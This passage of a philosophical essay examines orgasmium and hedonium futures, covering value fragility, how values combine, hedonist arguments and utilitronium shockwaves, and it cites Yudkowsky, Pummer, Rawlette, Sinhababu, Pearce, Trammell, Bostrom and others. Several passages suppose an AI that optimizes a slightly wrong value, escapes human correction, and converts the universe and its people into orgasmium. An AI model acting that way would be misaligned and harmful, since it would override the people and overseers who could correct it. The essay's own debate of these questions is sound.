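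One reply to Hanson was that these lives vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that the people living them would find them unbearable if they were nearly as repetitive as a video game. This seems right. Hanson's examples show that people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does and don't always want to learn from it, but someone who loves bowling still has different conversations at the bowling alley each week.

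People may dislike repetition only because pleasure fades. One reader observed that strawberries every six months may stay about as good as ever, because our interest recovers in between. Many of us would also like to hear a favorite song again as if for the first time. If fading pleasure is the whole problem, orgasmium avoids it. Yudkowsky would then have to say that endless repetition is a loss even when every repetition feels as good as the first. We can't tell from ordinary boredom whether he is right, because for us pleasure nearly always fades with repetition.

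Orgasmium also repeats the same experience across space. Each piece feels its own bliss and is unaware of the others, so nobody experiences the repetition. We can object to this repetition only if we think an extra copy of a good experience is worth less than the original.

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai defends the intuition that extra copies of the same mind add less value than the first. He imagines that you live in one of 100 identical simulations whose owners are running out of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. Both options leave one copy on average, so someone who adds up the value of each copy is indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain. He thinks the same intuition explains why people see so little value in an AI filling the universe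 with copies of one very happy mind.

Some readers put his preference down to ordinary risk aversion. But people usually avoid risks with money because their first hundred dollars does them more good than their last hundred, so this explanation works only if later copies are worth less, which is the point in dispute. Another reader raises a stronger objection by quoting Bostrom, who finds it farfetched that torturing somebody could be any less wrong because an exact copy of their brain state exists elsewhere. If a second copy of an agony is as bad as the first, it's hard to see why a second copy of a bliss isn't as good. Dai says he doesn't know how to solve the problem.

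### Futures with one value missing

Less than two weeks after the essay on boredom, Yudkowsky argued more generally in *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. He thinks losing any one of several values would be enough to ruin everything, though he doesn't say this of every value. Two of his examples are close to orgasmium.

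He first imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach.

He then imagines a mind that knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything. It becomes its own experience machine, feeling that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the things they are about. If it pursued only the feelings, he says, the future would be dull, because even the mind's sense of novelty would be false.

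A future that replays one experience and a future with a deluded mind both keep much more of what we value than orgasmium does. The replayed experience could be an afternoon with friends, and the deluded mind at least has a rich inner life. Anyone who finds these futures nearly worthless should think the same of orgasmium. Someone who thinks they sound rather good may still reject orgasmium, but not on the grounds that losing a single value makes a future nearly worthless.

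Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't correct endless repetition, because its own values would give it no reason to consider the repetition a mistake. He also denies that he is being provincial. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he thinks that human values make such a galaxy appealing, and that it won't come about unless something with those values works to create it.

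Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, isn't convinced that small errors in an AI's values are so dangerous. Yudkowsky's examples leave out a whole value, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine that learns what faces look like from examples will be slightly wrong in many ways, but most of what it produces looks very much like a face. She guesses that learned values would be off in this milder way. If no AI takes over suddenly, she thinks much depends on whether people can correct the errors faster than AI gains influence, which she considers an open empirical question.

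Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, explains how even a small error might matter. Two scoring rules can give similar results in ordinary cases and still give their top scores to completely different arrangements of matter, out of all those physically possible. An AI that searches hard enough for the top score on the slightly wrong rule may find an arrangement whose score is no longer any guide to its score on the right one. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who notes that different moralities all support giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but that utilitarianism taken to its extreme would require us to "tile the universe with rats on heroin." Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that value is fragile, because someone would still have to explain when and why the two rules diverge.

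He also points out that if value is this fragile, the differences between humans' own values are a serious problem. Some of his friends are fine with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If they would still think so after careful reflection, they are no better than paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards. Even hedonists might split into factions that want slightly different versions of perfect pleasure, "hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc", and each might regard the others' universes as wasted.

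Grace's doubts make it less likely that an AI with roughly human values would produce orgasmium by accident, but they don't make orgasmium more attractive, because it still leaves out whole values. Carlsmith's doubts are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, because if thoughtful people disagree about whether repetition matters, we can't determine from human values alone whether orgasmium would be a disaster.

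### Adding values and multiplying them

Even an AI that values many things might fill the universe with orgasmium. It depends on how the values combine.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, friendship and discovery. It gets 10 points for each unit it spends on pleasure, 2 for each unit on friendship and 1 for each unit on discovery. If its total score is the sum of the three, it spends everything on pleasure and gets 1,000 points. Dividing the resources equally would get it about 433. The AI spends nothing on friendship, even though friendship would add to its score, because each unit earns more points when spent on pleasure.

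If the AI's total score is the product of the three, spending everything on pleasure gives 1,000 × 0 × 0 = 0, and the best it can do is to spend a third of its resources on each. A third possibility is that each value has diminishing returns. Suppose the AI adds up the scores as before, but each score is proportional to the square root of the resources spent on it, so that spending four times as much only doubles the score.

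| How the values combine | Best division of 100 units | Score for all pleasure, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 100 on pleasure | 100% |
| Adding, with diminishing returns | About 95 on pleasure, 4 on friendship, 1 on discovery | About 98% |
| Multiplying | A third on each | 0% |

A pluralist who adds values up can conclude that the best universe is pure orgasmium, or mostly orgasmium if they allow for diminishing returns. Yudkowsky needs values to combine more like multiplication than addition, at least the values whose loss he thinks would ruin everything.

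Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that the value of the future could be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the best. For example, if a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only about 0.02. In a model with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

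But multiplication doesn't rule out tiling. In the example above, the AI could fill a third of the universe with orgasmium, a third with copies of the best possible friendship and a third with copies of the best possible discovery. If the values have to come together in the same place, it could design one ideal planet and copy that. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value simply adds up across regions of space and time, some arrangement of matter gives the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future contains as many copies of that arrangement as possible. They say the arrangement could be a planet lasting for ages or "a brief and simple experience of bliss" on a computer the size of a sugar cube. To rule out every kind of tiling, we have to value variety across the whole universe, which brings back Dai's problem about copies.

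### The trouble with pluralism

In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) argues that pluralists struggle to combine values in any plausible way. He asks us to consider a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but with as much knowledge, friendship and other good things as we like. There seems to be a limit to how good such a life can be, however much knowledge we add. Hedonists can easily accept this, because they think the knowledge adds nothing. But a pluralist who simply adds values up can't, because on that view enough knowledge would outweigh any amount of agony.

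The pluralist could say that there is a limit to how much knowledge can improve a life, but only if that life contains too much pain. But then two lives could be identical except that one has just enough extra pain to cross the threshold. As both gained more and more knowledge, the life with less pain would get better without limit, while the other would not. Pummer finds it hard to believe that such a small amount of pain could matter so much.

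Alternatively, the pluralist could limit how much these goods can contribute to any life. Pummer supposes the limit is 1,000 points. Increasing these goods from 5 units to 200 might then raise their contribution from 300 points to 999, while increasing them from 500 units to 20 million would add less than a hundredth of a point. He finds that implausible too, since the second increase in goods is so much larger.

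Multiplying goods together doesn't avoid the problem. If a life's value is its pleasure times its knowledge, a life with no pleasure is worth nothing, but a life with the slightest pleasure can be arbitrarily good, given enough knowledge. Pummer is writing about individual lives, but the same problem arises for universes. On this view, a universe of orgasmium is worth nothing, yet adding one friendship and one discovery could make it enormously valuable.

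Pummer suggests that such problems may lead philosophers back to simple theories such as hedonism, a shift he calls "the big crunch". He doesn't think he has shown that hedonism is true. Similar questions about lives full of frustrated desires or irrational beliefs might favor some other simple theory. Hedonism also still faces the familiar experience machine objection. Even so, pluralists who reject orgasmium need to explain how their values combine, and every simple explanation so far has a drawback.

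### The same argument in reverse

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, that future might lose nearly everything of value. But if conscious experience is all that matters, a future of rich, varied lives could be a huge waste of resources that might have supported happiness machines.

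The size of the waste depends on how much more pleasure orgasmium gets from the same resources. There is some evidence that the best experiences are much better than the rest. In a survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt that he would have. We can't infer from any of this how much pleasure a machine designed for it could produce.

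Suppose, though, that orgasmium produces a thousand times as much pleasure as ordinary happy lives using the same resources. If hedonism is true and value simply adds up, a universe full of happy, varied lives has a thousandth of the value it could have had. Turning 1 percent of that universe into orgasmium would make it about eleven times as good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles with certain outcomes. By that measure, a 1 percent chance of a universe of orgasmium, with extinction otherwise, would be ten times as good as a guarantee of the happy, varied universe. They add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf. But for a hedonist, an AI that understood pleasure perfectly but allowed no two lives to be alike could lose 99.9 percent of the future's potential value.

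## How hedonistic utilitarians answer

Some hedonists accept the conclusion. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that refusing to become orgasmium is "a hedonistic utilitarian mistake, full stop," but made an exception for people who could do more good by staying human and making others happy. The commenter compared Yudkowsky's attachment to real discoveries with a dying woman's refusal of antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural.

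Other readers asked why any of this should matter to someone who doesn't want to be orgasmium. One said they would cease to exist in the process, and they didn't care how much the stuff replacing them enjoyed itself. To answer them, a hedonist has to show that pleasure is worth creating regardless of who feels it or whether anyone wants it.

### Knowing pleasure is good by feeling it

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that feeling good is what it means for something to be good in itself. She imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks these words both describe and evaluate the experiences. In her view, if we had never felt pleasure or pain, we might still pursue some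 things and avoid others, but we wouldn't know what it meant for anything to be worth having for its own sake.

Rawlette argues that the badness of pain is something we feel, not just a result of our disliking it. People on morphine can have the sensation of an injury without the feeling that it is bad. She also describes how Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients when they were about to injure themselves, but the patients carried on. A colleague told Brand that the system would never work "unless the signal really hurts." When the team tried a painful signal, patients switched it off.

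The classic objection to definitions like Rawlette's comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" doesn't. Rawlette answers that the first seems to be a real question because a pleasure can be bad overall. She accepts that a torturer's enjoyment is as good in itself as equal enjoyment from nursing an injured bird, but says a taste for torture does enormous harm to everyone else. She thinks it makes no sense, however, to ask whether pleasant feelings could be intrinsically bad in every way.

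Rawlette also answers the objection that we would cease to exist. She doubts that there is any lasting self that gives us more reason to promote our own future pleasure than a stranger's. If she is right, it doesn't matter that orgasmium wouldn't be us.

Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, objects that "feels good" and "ought to be promoted" are different claims. A nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, can agree that a hot bath feels good, and even that he couldn't be wrong about this, but still deny that anyone has a reason to bring such feelings about. Rawlette connects the two claims with a definition, but experiencing pleasure can't show that the definition is correct. This objection seems right, and it matters especially for orgasmium, because Rawlette's test shows at most that pleasure is good in some way, which most pluralists already believe. The case for a universe of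 nothing but pleasure also needs her definition, and someone who thinks friendship is good in itself has little reason to accept it.

Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he thinks it is foolish to sneer at the best possible pleasure. He says that, to whoever felt it, this pleasure would seem more like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love" than like the twitching lab rat on heroin we tend to picture.

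### Why a hedonist might distrust every other value

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that pleasure is probably the *only* good thing. He starts from the idea that we should trust a belief as much as we trust the process that produced it. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs, 954 of them are true, and we know nothing else, we should give its next belief a 95.4 percent chance of being true.

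Sinhababu thinks most moral beliefs do badly by this standard. When two people contradict each other about an objective fact, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* gives an example from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. In the poem, this is a minor event in a happy ending. Many societies have also considered genocide permissible or even a duty. Evolution is a second reason for doubt, because it shaped our moral feelings to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, which doesn't obviously require those feelings to be accurate.

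Sinhababu thinks these doubts don't apply to one process, looking inward at what an experience is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that the experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying a meal can tell in the same way that the pleasure is good. He compares looking inward to using Galileo's telescope, which had proved reliable for distant things on Earth, so people had reason to trust it when it showed moons around Jupiter. Sinhababu admits that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, but says that eating or drinking something tasty convinces him again.

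Sinhababu's argument may be the best reply a hedonist has to Yudkowsky, because it works even if everyone finds orgasmium repellent. Status quo bias explains only part of people's refusal to enter the experience machine. But Sinhababu can set aside the whole refusal, along with the feeling that endless repetition is a waste, because both come from the same kind of moral intuition that led people to approve of Telemachus.

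But people disagree about pleasure too. One reader of Sinhababu pointed out that some people introspect and don't conclude that pleasure is good. Tranquilists, for example, think that what matters is freedom from craving and distress, and that adding pleasure to a contented mind doesn't improve it. Sinhababu says that people who think a pleasure is bad have let something else, such as guilt about sex, overrule what they found by introspection. That may explain a puritan's view, but it's harder to see what is misleading the tranquilist. And if hedonists can blame disagreement about pleasure on something other than introspection, people who value friendship can explain disagreement about friendship the same way.

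### Shockwaves and gradients

David Pearce, who has argued for thirty years that we should use genetic engineering to abolish suffering, agrees that classical utilitarianism seems to require orgasmium. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce 2019) describes self-copying probes that spread "utilitronium", his term for matter optimized for raw bliss, at nearly the speed of light through our galaxy, our local cluster of galaxies and the supercluster around it. The expansion of the universe would probably put everything beyond that out of reach. A utilitarian can't dismiss the project as too remote, because a pleasure counts just as much if it happens thousands of years from now.

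Pearce thinks this reverses the usual view of which utilitarians are dangerous. People worry about negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, because the quickest way to end suffering is to end life. But once technology has abolished suffering, a negative utilitarian has nothing left to do, while a classical utilitarian still has to convert everyone into orgasmium, however happy they already are.

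He doesn't find the idea of endless bliss ridiculous. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasted too long, or that they lost their sense of identity during it, and he asks why anyone should want a far better one to stop. He suspects that the prospect doesn't appeal to people partly because they feel the bliss wouldn't be theirs.

Pearce instead proposes life with "gradients" of bliss, in which people still have better and worse moments, but the worst are better than the best we have now. If human experience today runs from −10 to +10, Pearce's posthumans might live between +90 and +100. Putting a hand on a hot stove would take them down to +90, and the drop would make them move it, as pain does for us. They could keep their memories, their friends and most of what they care about. Orgasmium always feels the same, so it can't learn anything from its feelings. Pearce therefore thinks that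 uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, and that intelligent beings would have to remain to look after the universe.

A classical utilitarian could reply that orgasmium doesn't need to be intelligent if unconscious machines maintain it, and that a pleasure level of 100 everywhere is then better than levels ranging from 90 to 100. Pearce says only that classical utilitarians must work for gradients "for the foreseeable future".

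Pearce's more basic reason for rejecting the shockwave is that he isn't a classical utilitarian. In an interview that Pearce and Joy (2025) published as *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he calls himself a negative utilitarian and says this view wouldn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization to make room for more bliss. He still wants the future to be sublime, because he counts even a twinge of boredom or regret as suffering. More awkwardly, he thinks it would have been better if life as evolution made it had never existed, though he disclaims any wish to end the world. He also doesn't want to preserve humans as they are, and says that we "should be reprogrammed or retired".

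### Why the best universe might be mediocre

Even a hedonist who launches a shockwave might not fill the universe with the most intense bliss possible. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that this depends on costs. If each increase in intensity costs more than the last, an AI gets more total pleasure by making many mediocre experiences than by making a few superb ones. (The name probably alludes to "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for lives that are barely worth living.)

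Suppose it takes 4 units of resources to make any mind at all, plus the square of the intensity of its pleasure. A mind with pleasure of intensity 1 then costs 5 units, and one with pleasure of intensity 10 costs 104. An AI with 1,040 units could use them in these ways:

| Intensity of pleasure | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 208 | 208 |
| 2 | 8 | 130 | 260 |
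| 10 | 104 | 10 | 100 |

The best choice is an intensity of 2. If the AI made each mind five times as happy as that, it could support only a thirteenth as many minds, and total happiness would fall by more than half.

The advantage of mediocrity shrinks when the AI can't keep expanding. If it has a deadline, each new planet it reaches has less time left to produce pleasure, so at some point it does better by improving the planets it already has. If the example had room for only 20 minds, the AI should use 52 units on each, which produces an intensity of about 6.9. Trammell therefore expects the best level of pleasure to be generally higher over finite periods.

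Nobody knows how many resources pleasure requires, and if intense pleasure required few, the argument would fail. But if the argument succeeds, it makes the hedonist's position less appealing. Carlsmith could ask us to imagine something oceanic and victorious, but Trammell's AI would still replace us with copies of one efficient pattern, and each copy might feel only mildly pleased.

### Keeping one galaxy

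Pearce suggests sending the shockwave around us, so that orgasmium fills the rest of the reachable universe and people living on gradients of bliss keep a small island in the middle. He thinks this would satisfy most objectors, since few people would mind if somebody converted a rock on the far side of the moon into orgasmium.

Bostrom makes a similar proposal, which Haggstrom quotes and criticizes. Bostrom imagines that we tell an AI to do whatever is morally right, and it discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. He would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies into orgasmium. If every galaxy can produce the same amount of pleasure, this gives up about one part in a hundred billion of the total. Bostrom admits that someone who prefers this doesn't always put morality first, but he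 says the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Haggstrom doubts that it is. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between the two plans. The other galaxies become orgasmium either way, so he thinks only the Milky Way should count in judging the choice, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. In the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. For every being in the preserve, a billion trillion happier beings would never exist. Haggstrom asks whether this wouldn't be by far the most immoral act ever carried out on Earth.

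If a hundred billion galaxies could each hold 10^45 beings, losing 10^45 of them would be a loss of only one hundred-billionth of the total, but still an enormous number. A hedonistic utilitarian adds up pleasure, and plenty of pleasure elsewhere doesn't make a loss smaller, so on that view Haggstrom is right. The comparison with murder is less convincing to anyone else, because the beings Bostrom leaves out never exist, while the other plan kills living people whom his preserve would protect.

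Bostrom can also defend his claim about giving morality great weight. We would say that a billionaire who gives away everything except one cent cares a great deal about charity, even if that cent could have done some good. The galaxy differs from the cent in how much good it could do. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might be tempted by the argument from fractions too, but neither gives a hedonist's reason for keeping the galaxy.

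### Pleasure without happy lives

A 2022 post on the EA Forum argues that many people who think they want to maximize pleasure really want as many happy lives as possible. At present the two goals coincide, because the only way we know to produce a lot of pleasure is to help people and animals live well. Once we can produce pleasure directly, maximizing it will probably leave a world without anything much like a happy life.

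If the few seconds of joy at a marriage proposal were run on a loop, each repetition might feel wonderful, but there would be no courtship before it and no marriage after it. Or the pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce might turn out to belong to minds about as simple as a butterfly's. We could then create more pleasure by filling the universe with such minds than by using the same resources to support happy human lives. Someone who became a hedonist because they wanted people to flourish would have good reason to reconsider hedonism.

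A committed hedonist would say the argument reverses the explanation, because we care about happy lives only as our best source of pleasure so far. Rawlette accepts that a very happy pig may have a more valuable life than a barely happy human, and she could presumably accept the butterflies too. The argument is therefore better at persuading people who hadn't noticed the difference between happy lives and pleasure than at refuting those who had.

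One reply to the post was that real hedonists wouldn't fill the universe with pleasure, because they aren't certain that hedonism is true. Sinhababu, for example, concludes only that pleasure is probably the sole good, and says we should doubt other moral facts rather than deny them.

How much this doubt would restrain a hedonist depends on how they weigh it. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in hedonism and 20 percent confident in pluralism, and scores each possible universe from 0 to 100 on each view. A universe of orgasmium scores 100 on hedonism and 0 on pluralism, for an expected score of 80. A universe of varied, happy lives scores 100 on pluralism and, say, 1 on hedonism, for an expected score of about 21. If this person picks the option with the highest expected score, they still fill the universe with orgasmium. But if they think one galaxy would give a pluralist half of what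 a pluralist wants, Bostrom's compromise scores about 90, so they keep the Milky Way and convert the rest.

Doubt gives a hedonist a better reason to wait. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that once everyone is orgasmium, nobody is left to discover a better kind of bliss or a good argument against hedonism. If further thought could settle the question, the person in the example could expect to score 100 instead of 80 or 90. Waiting a thousand years would use up only a ten-millionth of a ten-billion-year future.

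This argument explains well why a sensible hedonist wouldn't start converting people into orgasmium tomorrow. It doesn't defend hedonism itself, because the only reason it gives for restraint is the chance that hedonism is false. If a thousand years of philosophy confirmed hedonism, that reason would disappear. An AI built with hedonism as its final goal would not have that reason even now.
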